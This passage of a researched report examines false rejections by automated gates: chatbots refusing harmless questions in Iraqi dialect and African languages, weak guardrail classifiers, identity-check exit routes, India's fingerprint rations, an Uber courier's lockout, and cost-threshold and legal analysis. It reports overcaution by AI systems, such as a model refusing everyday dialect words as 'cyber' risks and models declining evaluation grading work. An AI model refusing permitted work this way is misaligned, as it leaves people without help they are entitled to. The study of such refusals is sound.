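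The clearest case of dialect causing refusals comes from Iraq. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, tested 27 models on Iraqi Arabic and on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in most writing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused seven questions in Iraqi Arabic and none in Standard Arabic. Six of the seven came from a set of 50 on understanding the dialect and were about everyday words such as *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good") and *jahhal* ("children"). The other 26 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models from the same generation as Fable 5, refused nothing in either variety.

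Claude Fable 5 refused the same seven questions in three separate runs, so the refusals were not random. Each time, the service returned only a notice that the request had been refused under the category "cyber", with an explanation that mentioned restrictions on harmful cybersecurity content. The model correctly answered almost every dialect question it did not refuse, and it has stricter safeguards than the two Claude models that answered. The fault therefore probably lies in those safeguards and not in the model's knowledge of Iraqi Arabic.

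Alseelawi and Aljumaily suggest that the developers tuned the safeguards on text without the dialect, so ordinary Iraqi words looked abnormal. This explanation fits how other gates treat unfamiliar inputs, but the researchers did not test it. The sample was also small. With six refusals in 50 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 24 percent. There were only 20 comparable questions in Standard Arabic, and a model that refused 12 percent of questions at random would have an 8 percent chance of refusing none of them.

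The two main findings are compatible. Dialect doesn't make chatbots in general refuse more often, but it can make a particular safeguard fail, and testing only in the standard language would not reveal this. An audit of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus found that dialect can also lower the quality of an answer without causing a refusal.

### Languages with little training text

Some languages have far more text available for training than others. One large web collection that Azime and colleagues consulted contains about 2,400 megabytes of Swahili but 5 megabytes of Wolof, which about five million people speak, mostly in Senegal. Developers call languages like Wolof "low-resource".

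Azime and colleagues built a set of roughly 2,000 prompts per language to test safety in ten African languages. They used an AI model to devise situations specific to each country and to write two harmless and two harmful prompts for each situation. In one situation, criminals posed as aid organizations in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its prompts included a harmless question about how to register a charity there and a harmful request for a fraudulent email. Native speakers checked the machine translations of the prompts and labeled each prompt safe or unsafe.

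Specialized guardrail models did badly on F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases. Half of the prompts were harmless, so random guessing would score about 50 percent, and nearly half of the guardrail models scored 53 percent or less. Llama Guard and WildGuard mainly let harmful prompts through, while the others leaned toward flagging harmless ones. Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier this weak. The leading commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds when asked to classify the same prompts.

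A user may get no usable help even without a false alarm. The next table gives scores out of 100 for the language quality of the models' answers to these prompts.

| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Azime and colleagues use the term "incidental non-assistance" for answers that are incoherent, break off early or come in the wrong language. For someone who asked a harmless question, such an answer has the same effect as a refusal, but a count of refusals would miss it. If the request was harmful, the useless answer could be mistaken for good safety behavior. A less cautious safety policy would not help these users, because the model needs to get better at their language.

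GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the scores and may have favored GPT-5.6 Luna because both are OpenAI models. Human reviewers checked samples of Sol's safety and quality labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba and agreed with at least 87 percent of them in each language.

Some of the other models the researchers considered for this grading job refused to do it. Even after repeated attempts, Claude Fable 5 failed to grade 3.4 percent of cases with a harmless prompt in English and 10.8 percent of those in an African language. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol graded all the harmless cases in English and in African languages, but Gemini failed to grade 5 percent of cases with a harmful prompt in English and 36 percent of those in African languages. Grading an answer to a sensitive question is an unusual task, so these rates may not apply to people who ask the questions themselves.

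Refusals were much rarer for ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages to four commercial models. It counted a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information, so the count would miss answers that were merely poor. Gemini 3 Flash never refused, and GPT-5.4 refused about two of its 3,600 questions. The older GPT-4o refused about 16, of which 14 were in Swahili or Zulu. The gap between languages was therefore small in GPT-4o and had nearly disappeared in the newer models.

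Most leading models appear to explicitly refuse few harmless questions in low-resource languages, though Claude Fable 5 may be an exception. Weak guardrail models and poor answers are better documented than these refusals, and they mostly affect people who use smaller or cheaper systems.

### Reducing wrongful refusals

More safety training can make a model refuse less often if the training is in the right languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a method that uses templates to extend safety training to many languages. The table shows how often two open models refused harmless prompts on safety grounds, before and after this training. The prompts are difficult because each is a close variant of a harmful one.

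| Language | Apertus before | Apertus after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 14.3% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Bengali | 5.2% | 0% | 20.8% | 1.1% |
| Basque | 22.1% | 0% | 22.0% | 4.9% |
| Dutch | 14.6% | 0% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Chinese | 8.6% | 0% | 5.9% | 0% |

The improvement extended to Basque, one of 16 held-out languages. These figures cover only harmless prompts, and a model that answered everything would also score zero, so a developer would have to check separately for missed harms.

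The "before" columns also show that models don't always refuse most often in low-resource languages. Apertus refused more often in Dutch than in Bengali, and a third model, Olmo, refused 38.9 percent of the harmless prompts in Dutch but only 6.5 percent in Amharic. One possible reason is that a model must partly understand a prompt to mistake it for a dangerous one.

Azime and colleagues tried to improve both the classifiers and the answers. They trained a guardrail model with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on their African data. It performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size, which matters for organizations that can't afford large ones. They also trained chatbots on pairs of prompts and suitable responses. For Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, this raised the F1 score for telling safe from unsafe prompts in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8 percent.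 The language quality of its answers rose from 35 to 47 out of 100, which is still poor.

The format of the training examples made a large difference. One version taught the model to state whether a request was safe, and what kind of risk it posed, before answering. With this format, the language score of AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a small model already adapted to African languages, fell from 39 to 19. With plain pairs of prompts and responses, the score rose to 55.

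Developers also need a reliable way to count refusals in each language. An existing multilingual refusal detector scored below 70 percent on the African data, partly because it had not been trained on African languages and processed only the beginning of long texts. A detector that Azime and colleagues trained for the purpose scored above 90 percent. A developer who relied on the older tool could conclude that a change had reduced refusals when the tool had failed to detect them.

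### How people react to a refusal

The wording of a refusal affects how people take it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate 3,840 chatbot responses. Each participant made eight requests, acting out a harmless motive in half of them, such as collecting jokes for a book, and a malicious motive in the other half, such as finding jokes to offend people. After each request, they read a prepared response, which could be a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, a general answer without usable details, or a full answer.

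People liked full answers best, whatever motive they were assigned. They liked general answers next best, and these cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Giving a reason or offering related information helped less. The participants were playing a role, and the study did not examine how people react when a chatbot repeatedly misjudges their own dialect or language.

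When a chatbot can't tell whether a request is harmful, a general answer gives an honest user at least something. Zheng and colleagues define this response as one that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no statement that anything has been withheld. A user who needs the missing detail may not realize that rephrasing the question could help. The developer may also receive fewer complaints and so learn less about false rejections. A chatbot could avoid this by saying plainly what its general answer leaves out, an option the study did not test.

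Zheng and colleagues tested nine chatbot models and found that they seldom gave general answers of this kind on their own and used other kinds of refusal more often. Reward models, which shape this behavior during training, often ranked the general answer last.

Refusals have become less apologetic. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4 percent or fewer. Across all 16 models, 70 percent of refusals gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request could cause. Such reasons may suit the harmful requests in the study, but someone who asked an innocent question would receive an accusation along with the refusal.

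## What happens after a rejection

Two gates that reject the same number of genuine users can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how many of them find a way out of the rejection before it becomes a lockout.

### From false rejection to lockout

The lockout rate is the product of two numbers:

Lockout rate = false rejection rate × share of false rejections that no exit route corrects in time

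Suppose a bank's gate serves two groups of genuine customers.

| Group | False rejections | Rescued in time | Not rescued | Locked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 20% | 2% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 60% | 12% |

The gate rejects group B twice as often as group A, and the exit routes fail three times as often for group B's rejected members, so group B's lockout rate is six times as high. If better software halved group B's false rejections, its lockout rate would fall from 12 percent to 6 percent. If the exit routes worked as well for group B as for group A, the rate would fall to 4 percent, even with the old software.

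The people most likely to be rejected are often also the least able to get the rejection corrected, because whatever caused it can also keep them from reporting it. A blind customer who can't line up a photo of an ID may also be unable to use the online form for reporting the problem.

The share of rejected people who are rescued also depends on how long they can wait. A December payment from HMRC came too late to prevent a lockout for a family that needed its suspended child benefit by mid-November 2025.

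### The exit routes

| Exit route | What it costs the person | When it fails | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | A minute or two | The cause is lasting, such as a drooping eyelid | Trying details or fakes until something passes |
| Another document or biometric | Finding it, or paying for it | The person has none, or the second check relies on the same features | Choosing the weakest check on offer |
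| A vouching person | Asking a favor and revealing private matters | Nobody suitable can pass the check themselves | Bringing an accomplice |
| A visit in person | Travel and time off work | The office is too far away or has closed | Sending a lookalike with a stolen ID |
| Provisional access | Little at first | It ends before anyone has settled the case | Taking the money and disappearing |
| Human review | Waiting | The reviewer has the same poor picture, or trusts the machine | Deepfakes, manipulation or bribery |
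| Appeal | Weeks or months, documents, perhaps a lawyer | The person never hears of it, or gives up | Forged evidence |

Retrying helps users who were rejected by chance. If a gate rejects 10 percent of genuine users at random on each attempt, only one in 1,000 will fail three times in a row. Retrying does little when the cause is lasting, such as the shape of someone's eyes.

A clear error message makes a retry more useful, but it also helps thieves. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the American federal rules for enrolling people in online services, warns of "data washing", in which a thief cleans up stolen personal details until they look legitimate. The rules therefore require services to prevent rejected applicants from working out which of their details match official records. As a result, an honest applicant whose name differs between two records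 may never learn why the check failed.

A second check corrects fewer wrongful rejections if it relies on the same features as the first. Suppose two checks each reject 10 percent of genuine users, and passing either one is enough. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of users fail both, so the second check corrects nine out of ten of the first check's wrongful rejections. If both checks compare faces, and half of those who fail the first also fail the second, 5 percent of users are locked out.

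Other kinds of proof don't use the face. The federal rules set three levels of assurance, and at the lowest, applicants can prove that an ID is theirs by returning a code sent to an address linked to it, reporting the amount of a tiny bank payment, or logging in to a related account. These routes don't help someone with no fixed address, bank account or phone.

Each additional route also gives attackers a choice. If impostors fool the face check 1 percent of the time but can intercept 5 percent of mailed codes, they will choose the mailed code. The operator then has to make the fallback about as secure as the main check or limit what it unlocks.

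Someone who is homeless or who lost their papers in a disaster can have another person vouch for their identity. Temoshok and colleagues call this person an applicant reference. The reference must pass an identity check at least as strict as the applicant's, and the service records who vouched for whom. These rules make it riskier to use an accomplice, but someone whose friends and relatives also lack documents has nobody to ask.

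At an office, staff can see the applicant's real face and card, so a deepfake won't work. The trip can be long, as it was for many older Americans when the Social Security Administration restricted telephone checks. The federal rules let services give applicants a code so they can start online and finish in person without losing the steps they have completed.

Provisional access means serving people while the check continues. HMRC now does this by giving families a month to answer before it suspends payments. In the earlier invented example, a benefits screen flagged 4,950 honest claims and 900 fraudulent ones. If each claim is worth $200 a week and the agency keeps paying for four weeks, it pays $720,000 to fraudsters and $3.96 million to honest people who would otherwise have waited. The case for provisional access is weaker when a single payment is large and the operator can't get it back.

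Appeals can have a high success rate and still help few of the people rejected. Most people who appealed to California's unemployment agency during the pandemic won, but the winners made up less than 5 percent of everyone the agency had rejected. Some of the others were not entitled to benefits, so this figure doesn't show how many people were wrongly shut out.

### Fingerprints and food rations in India

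India's Public Distribution System provides subsidized grain to poor households through local shops, but some of the grain never reaches those households. To reduce this loss, known as leakage, the state of Jharkhand began requiring a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, the national identity system, before a household could collect its ration. A genuine customer can fail the check because manual labor has worn down their fingerprints, the shop's connection is down, or nobody has linked their ration card to an Aadhaar number. A relative's fingerprint may work when the customer's own is too worn, but it doesn't help when the connection is down.

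*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the reforms with a large randomized experiment and with natural experiments. In the randomized experiment, areas introduced the fingerprint checks in random order, so later differences between them could be attributed to the checks. A natural experiment uses a change that the government made for its own reasons, so other causes are harder to rule out. Over the course of the reforms, corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

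Researchers dispute how much of the fall in corruption came from the fingerprint checks. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by Drèze and several co-authors, objects that summaries of the research wrongly suggested there was experimental evidence that leakage fell after the checks began. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation.

The disagreement matters because the reform had two stages. Fingerprint checks create a record of who collected grain, but they don't change how much grain the state sends to a shop. In the second stage, Jharkhand used these records to reduce the shops' supplies. Leakage fell, but beneficiaries also received less. This stage was not randomized, so the experiment gives better evidence about the effects of the checks alone than about the combination of checks and supply cuts that reduced leakage.

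The figure of 1.5 to 2 million doesn't show whether people went without rations for a month or a year. But a single missed month can leave a household without grain it depends on, even if the shop serves it the next month. As with fraud screens, savings are a poor measure of success, because they include grain that eligible families stopped receiving.

### The Uber Eats courier

Uber used selfie checks to make sure that nobody else was working under a courier's name. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, England, lost access to the Uber Eats app on April 30, 2021, and could no longer get work through it. Uber restored his account on September 16, 139 days later.

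No court established what went wrong. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), a preliminary judgment, sets out Uber's version. Couriers could choose whether software or human reviewers compared their selfie with their profile photo. Manjang completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He passed all 36 for which he chose the software and failed one of the seven for which he chose human reviewers, on December 1. Under Uber's rules, a courier failed a human review if at least two of three reviewers rejected the selfie.

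Uber asked Manjang to register a substitute, in case somebody else had been making the deliveries. When he did not, Uber kept the failure on file, and he continued working. Uber said the deactivation was triggered by four login attempts on April 28 and 29, whose locations and times suggested that a second person was using the account. The judge noted that Uber had provided no documents about this activity.

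The ways to challenge the rejection then failed one after another. Uber first told Manjang that he had shared his account. Less than three hours later, it told him that he had failed a face check, although its records showed no failed check that day. He replied that the algorithm seemed racist and asked for a human to look at his photos. The support staff who answered could not see the face-check records and did not pass his complaint to the review team. One agent assured him that Uber had reviewed the account. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) records his lawyer quoting Uber's later admission that it was "unable to establish what review (if any) took place".

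When Uber finally examined the case, the December selfie was no longer available, for privacy reasons. The company could not confirm the failure, so it restored the account. It later recovered the picture, which was dark but probably showed Manjang. The mistake had not affected him in December, but it stayed on file and may have counted against him in April.

Nobody told Manjang that he could work again. Uber blamed staff absences and confusion over which team should have notified him. It investigated more closely only after the press reported that he planned to sue.

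Uber tried to have the claim dismissed without a trial. The judge refused in July 2022 because the facts were too unclear, and largely confirmed the decision after another hearing in September 2023. Manjang settled in March 2024, eight months before a 17-day final hearing was due to begin. Uber paid him but admitted no liability, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's presentation *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*. The commission, Britain's equality regulator, and a drivers' union had funded the case, and Manjang said he could not have brought it without help.

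The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* attributes Manjang's suspension to a failed recognition check and an automated process. Uber's account contradicts this. The two accounts agree more closely on his ability to challenge the suspension. The commission complains that he had no "clear and effective route to challenge the technology", and Uber accepts that his complaint never reached the right team. Even so, Uber is quoted in BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* as saying that its checks include "robust human review".

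The case also shows why an operator's records can understate the trouble people have. If a selfie was too unclear to check, the courier had to take another, and Uber did not log this as a failure. Manjang said the app prompted him for photos several times a day and alleged that it prompted white couriers less often. The tribunal never tested that allegation.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

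According to Uber, human reviewers wrongly rejected Manjang's face, but the software never did. Seven human reviews are too few to show whether the reviewers or the software were more reliable, but they do show that a human reviewer can cause a false rejection as well as correct one.

Adding reviewers helps less when they all see the same photo. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 10 percent of genuine selfies, and their errors are independent, a majority vote would wrongly reject 2.8 percent. But a photo that is too dark for one reviewer is probably too dark for the others.

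Reviewers may also defer to the machine and reject people they would have accepted without knowing its verdict. The evidence from fraud screens is mixed. Dutch tax officials hastily confirmed many of the cases the model flagged, and Michigan's fraud findings still had a significant error rate when staff had some part in them. British caseworkers seem to have corrected the advances model more often, at least for older people. DWP does not tell them that the model referred a request to them, so they have less to defer to.

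None of these cases directly measures how much the staff deferred to the machine, because both may have made the same mistake for the same reason. To tell these explanations apart, an operator would have to give reviewers the same cases with and without the machine's verdict and compare their decisions.

The American rules take the opposite approach to DWP's. If a service lets a human helper assist someone who has failed a fraud check, it must give the helper a summary of the failure. This can make a real fraudster easier to spot, but it also reveals the software's result before the helper has formed a view. The rules do more to ensure that staff are skilled, requiring those who compare faces to have training, suitable images and a yearly test, including when they review a rejection by the software.

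### What the American guidelines require

The rules are in SP 800-63-4, the fourth edition of the federal identity guidelines (NIST, 2025). They cover federal online services, and other organizations may follow them voluntarily. They distinguish requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and much of the help for people a service rejects is only recommended.

| Situation | Required | Recommended |
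|---|---|---|
| Any failure, delay or difficulty | A complaints process that is easy to find and use, and an assessment of whether it works | |
| Errors and exceptions in general | A documented way to handle them | Trusted referees; applicant references |
| Failed fraud check | A procedure for resolving it | A trusted referee |
| Failed face comparison | The general complaints process | A trusted referee |
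| Face search suggests the applicant has already enrolled | Manual review before refusing | |
| Applicant under 18 | Allowing applicant references | |

A trusted referee is a trained person who can approve applicants whom the normal process can't handle, at an office or over video. Temoshok and colleagues list people who may need one, including disabled and older people, victims of identity theft and those without a bank account. If a service offers referees, it must tell the public how to reach them. It must also record why each case went to a referee and the reasons for any refusal. These records would let an auditor compare the referees' decisions with the machine's. But a service can comply without offering referees to adults if it has a complaints process, and that process doesn't need a deadline.

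Many people may need these exit routes even if the service meets the guidelines' accuracy limits. A document check may reject up to 10 percent of genuine documents, and a face comparison may fail to match up to 1 percent of genuine users. If the errors are independent, the two steps together can reject 10.9 percent of genuine applicants, or about one in nine. The liveness check may reject more. It must accept less than 7 percent of attacks, but the requirements don't limit how many genuine people it may turn away.

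The guidelines also limit differences between groups. If the face comparison wrongly rejects 0.6 percent of everyone, it may wrongly reject no more than 0.75 percent of any group, a rate 25 percent higher. The groups must include those defined by sex, age and skin tone where these affect accuracy, but the list does not mention disability. The limit applies only to the biometric step, not to what happens afterward. Suppose it applied to the whole gate in the invented example, with group A's false rejection rate of 10 percent treated as the overall rate. Group B's rate could then be at most 12.5 percent. With the exit routes unchanged, 7.5 percent of group B would still be locked out, almost four times the rate for group A.

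Someone who failed the automated check because they couldn't blink may face another request to move when they reach a human. During a video session, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move or to pass an object between the camera and their face, because a deepfake may not respond convincingly. The guidelines do not prescribe a particular movement, so the referee can choose one that the person is able to make.

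## What a gate should do when it is uncertain

Exit routes can only correct a refusal after it happens. Whether a gate should refuse a doubtful case depends on how likely the case is to be harmful and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost rule

The standard approach is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, as Elkan explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). For a gate, let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C_miss the cost of a missed harm and C_reject the cost of a false rejection. Letting the person through has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_reject. The gate should therefore block when

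p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_reject

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (C_miss + C_reject) > C_reject, so the cut-off is

p* = C_reject / (C_reject + C_miss)

If wrongly blocking someone is as bad as missing a harm, the gate should block when harm is more likely than not. If missing a harm is three times as bad, the cut-off falls to 25 percent, the value in a worked example in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023). If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1 percent. A gate that blocks 100 people at exactly that level of suspicion turns away 99 innocent people to stop one harmful act, which under this rule is neither better nor worse than letting all 100 through.

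Like Chow's rule for abstention, the formula requires the true probability, which already reflects the base rate, not a classifier's raw score. If a car's software estimates a 6 percent chance of impairment for every driver with drooping eyelids, a 5 percent cut-off stops all of them from driving, even if they are no more likely to be drunk than anyone else.

### A car, a payment and a medical question

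The cut-off varies greatly with the situation. Most of the costs in this table are invented.

| Case | Cost of a false rejection | Cost of a missed harm | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car, driver can take a taxi | $50 | $1,000 | 4.8% |
| Parked car, driver needs a hospital | $5,000 | $1,000 | 83% |
| Benefit payment held for a day | $40 | $400 | 9.1% |
| Benefit payment stopped for months | $1,600 | $400 | 80% |
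| Chatbot, question about a dangerous dose | 1 unit | 100 units | 1.0% |

In the parked car example, the American figures given earlier imply roughly one death for every 10,000 drunk-driving trips. If a life is valued at $10 million, the average drunk trip costs $1,000, not counting injuries and damage. Since only about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver, the sensor's evidence has to multiply the odds of impairment by about 90 before the car should refuse to start. A car can't detect which trips are urgent, so an emergency override may help more than a different cut-off.

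A moving car needs a different formula, because stopping it is dangerous whether or not the driver is drunk. If D is the cost of that danger, the car should stop only when p × C_miss exceeds D, so the cut-off for p is D / C_miss. Suppose letting a drunk driver continue still costs $1,000. If the risk of pulling into a rest area costs $100, the cut-off is 10 percent. If the risk of stopping in a highway lane costs $2,000, the car should not stop there even if the driver is certainly drunk.

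If the gate misses a fraudulent benefit claim, the agency permanently loses $400. In the invented fraud screen described earlier, 15 percent of the flagged claims were fraudulent. At these costs, an average flag would justify a one-day hold but fall far short of justifying a suspension of several months.

In the chatbot example, a person asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Most people ask in order to stay safe, but a few may intend an overdose. If an overdose is 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the cut-off is 0.01 percent and the chatbot should refuse almost everybody. But the limit is printed on the package, so refusing might prevent only one in a hundred of these overdoses. Answering someone who intends an overdose should then count as only 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, which raises the cut-off to about 1 percent. If a needless refusal is also ten times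 as harmful as first assumed, as it might be if some honest users have already taken too many pills, the cut-off rises to 9.1 percent.

### What the rule leaves out

An operator who applies the rule may count only its own costs. Suppose a fraudulent account costs a bank $500 and turning away an honest customer costs it $5 in lost profit. The bank would reject anyone whose probability of fraud is above about 1 percent. If the customer also loses $100 because an employer can't pay their wages, the false rejection costs $105 in total, and the cut-off should be about 17 percent.

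False rejections also do more harm when they are repeated. A sober driver whose car won't start once needs a taxi, but one whose car won't start every morning has effectively lost the car, and perhaps a job. The rule treats each decision separately, so it doesn't account for this unless the operator gives more weight to false rejections of people who have already had several. A corrected rejection is also evidence that the person is genuine, which should lower p the next time. Uber did the opposite when it kept Manjang's failed selfie check on file.

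Consent matters most when the person who accepts a risk is the one who bears it. A customer may reasonably choose either a very strict check on their own savings account or a looser one, but a driver can't accept the risk of a crash on behalf of pedestrians. People who claim benefits have no other agency to turn to, so their agreement to a check is weak evidence that they find it acceptable.

Some losses are also permanent. Backdating a payment doesn't undo an eviction, and nothing can reverse a death caused by a drunk driver. If better evidence will arrive soon, the operator should favor an option that leaves both outcomes possible in the meantime, such as a short hold, even if an immediate decision appears to cause slightly less harm on average.

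Attackers can undermine an exception by imitating the people it is meant for. Suppose a bank lets customers skip the blink test if they say they can't do it. At first 100 honest customers and one impostor use this option, so p, the chance that a user is an impostor, is about 1 percent. If 99 more impostors start using it, p rises to 50 percent, and under the cost rule the bank might then have to close the option to everyone who needs it. The bank can avoid this by asking for different evidence rather than less, such as answers to varied questions on a video call.

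### The case for failing closed and the case against

Attackers can create uncertainty on purpose, which is another good reason to fail closed. If a gate opened whenever it was uncertain, a thief could get through just by dimming the lights or blurring a stolen document. The harms a gate misses can also fall on people who never agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians and victims of identity theft, and these harms often go unnoticed for longer than refusals do.

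This argument is a reason not to grant access on a doubtful picture alone, but it is not a reason to make the first refusal final. A second check that the thief can't spoil in the same way, such as a visit to a branch, separates the thief from an honest customer who took the picture in a dark kitchen. Delay can also hurt the customer more than the thief, since the thief can try another bank and the customer may need the money that day.

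The case for limiting exclusion depends on how unevenly the harm falls. A bank can spread its fraud losses across all its customers, but a lockout can leave one person without wages, a phone or a home. The same person may also fail at one gate after another, because a face that a bank's liveness check wrongly rejects may also be rejected by a phone company's. Operators bear little of this harm, so they will tend to refuse too many people unless something restrains them.

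However, the people harmed when a gate misses a threat can be just as vulnerable, like the blind people in Oommen and Sharma's study who had suffered data breaches. Every exit route also costs money and lets some attackers through. The case for limiting exclusion is therefore stronger at a bank or benefits office, which can absorb a loss, than in a car, where a mistake may kill a stranger.

### Between allowing and denying

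Much of this conflict comes from assuming that a gate can only open or stay shut. Chow's rule adds a third option, withholding a decision, and *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends it to mistakes that differ in cost. Suppose a gate can ask for more evidence at a cost of A, and that the evidence always settles the matter. Asking is cheaper than letting the person through when p × C_miss is greater than A, and cheaper than blocking when (1 − p) × C_reject is greater than A. It is the best option when

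A / C_miss < p < 1 − A / C_reject

Suppose a missed harm carries a loss of 100, a false rejection 10 and a request for evidence 1. The gate should then request evidence whenever the probability of harm is between 1 and 90 percent. If it could only allow or block, it would block everyone above 9.1 percent. The loss from a request depends on the person. If someone has to travel to a distant office and the loss rises to 8, the range shrinks to between 8 and 20 percent. When the loss from a request is above about 9.1, requesting evidence is never the best option.

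Other responses limit the harm without settling who is genuine.

| Response | Example | How it limits missed harms | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | A chime for a drowsy driver | The driver may take a break | People ignore frequent warnings |
| Slow down | A day's delay on a first transfer to a new recipient | A victim has time to notice | The rent may be due today |
| Limit the amount | Part of a payment now, the rest later | Each fraud is smaller | A fraudster can file many claims |
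| Serve provisionally | Benefits continue while the claimant answers questions | Losses stop after a fixed period | The agency may never recover the money |
| Ask for more evidence | Another document or a video call | Fewer impostors get through | Some genuine users can't supply it |
| Keep the essential part running | A frozen account that still pays for rent and food | The riskiest uses stop | Somebody has to decide what is essential |

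Limiting the first payment can work well because the first few dollars matter most to an honest person. Suppose a household is due $1,000 and the probability of fraud is 30 percent. If the household is honest, getting nothing does it $500 worth of harm, but getting $200 now and the rest later does only $50 worth.

| Paid now | Expected loss to fraud | Expected harm to an honest household | Total |
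|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| $200 | $60 | $35 | $95 |
| Nothing | $0 | $350 | $350 |

Paying $200 costs less than a third as much as either alternative, even though the agency still doesn't know whether the claim is honest.

ChatGPT's teen version similarly keeps most of the service available to adults whose age is in doubt. But people need different parts of the service, and an adult who uses a chatbot to write about a violent childhood may need the part that is restricted.

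### A cap for every group or the lowest total cost

The gate with the lowest total cost can be one that rejects a small group very often. An operator could instead set a maximum false rejection rate that applies to every group. Suppose the operator has to choose between two gates for 9,000 genuine users from a majority and 1,000 from a minority. A false rejection costs $10, a missed harm costs $100, and each gate misses 20 harms.

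| | Gate X | Gate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority users wrongly rejected | 180 (2%) | 450 (5%) |
| Minority users wrongly rejected | 200 (20%) | 60 (6%) |
| Cost of false rejections | $3,800 | $5,100 |
| Cost of missed harms | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total cost | $5,800 | $7,100 |

An operator that minimizes total cost chooses X. One with an 8 percent cap has to choose Y, which wrongly rejects 130 more people overall but 140 fewer from the minority.

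This result assumes that a rejection costs everyone $10. If it costs a minority user more than about $19, perhaps because exit routes work less well for them, Y also has the lower total cost. Operators rarely know these costs, so a cap offers some protection against underestimating them.

An operator could satisfy a limit on the ratio between groups by wrongly rejecting 20 percent of both, which helps nobody. An 8 percent cap on each group's wrongful rejections would rule this out. But an operator could meet the cap by loosening the gate for everyone, so it needs a separate limit on missed harms. A cap also protects only groups that someone has defined and measured. Caps make most sense for banking, benefits and other services people can't easily do without. Where a wrongful rejection is only a minor inconvenience, minimizing the total harm from both kinds of error is often a reasonable goal.

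### Separate thresholds and the law

An operator might try to meet a cap by giving the minority its own threshold. If the group's scores have only shifted, a separate threshold lets the gate treat equal risks equally. But if the operator accepts a 5 percent risk of an impostor from one group and only 1 percent from the other, the gate can treat two people differently even though they are equally likely to be impostors.

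Either policy uses group membership to decide whom to reject, which is legally risky. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally forbids treating someone less favorably because of race or sex, even for a good reason, but it allows treating disabled people more favorably. Calibrating a gate to each person, or offering every customer a choice of proofs, carries less legal risk.

Under Britain's Equality Act, a rule that is the same for everyone is still indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a characteristic such as race, sex or disability at a particular disadvantage, unless the operator shows that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law uses a similar test. The EU's discrimination directives cover race and sex in access to goods and services, but age and disability mainly at work, so protection for an older or disabled bank customer depends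 more on national law.

Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so the dispute is usually about proportionality. A court considers whether the gate serves its aim, whether a less harmful measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. This test can be stricter than the cost rule. If Marmot, the product with the fewest false rejections in the GSA study, stopped as many impostors as Dingo at a similar price, a company using Dingo would struggle to justify its higher rejection rate for Black users, even if Dingo prevented more harm than it caused.

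Disabled people in Britain can also rely on the duty to make reasonable adjustments. Service providers have to take reasonable steps to avoid putting disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, and have to plan for them before anyone complains. A bank whose app requires users to blink might offer a passive check or a video call instead. What counts as reasonable depends partly on cost and security. The duty suits people with rare conditions because it doesn't require a statistical comparison between large groups. A person with facial paralysis can show that they can't blink, even if they don't know how often the app rejects others like them.

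The Americans with Disabilities Act similarly requires public bodies and many businesses to make reasonable modifications unless these would fundamentally alter the service. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required consumer banking in the EU to be accessible, including the methods banks use to identify customers.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

The closest American equivalent of indirect discrimination is disparate impact, where a neutral policy falls more heavily on a protected group without an adequate business reason. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and several have since abandoned it.

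The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination, effective July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) promised to bring no more disparate impact claims and stopped enforcing its settlements with three car dealers, American Banker reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The health department has also eliminated the standard in a final rule, which KFF discusses in *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

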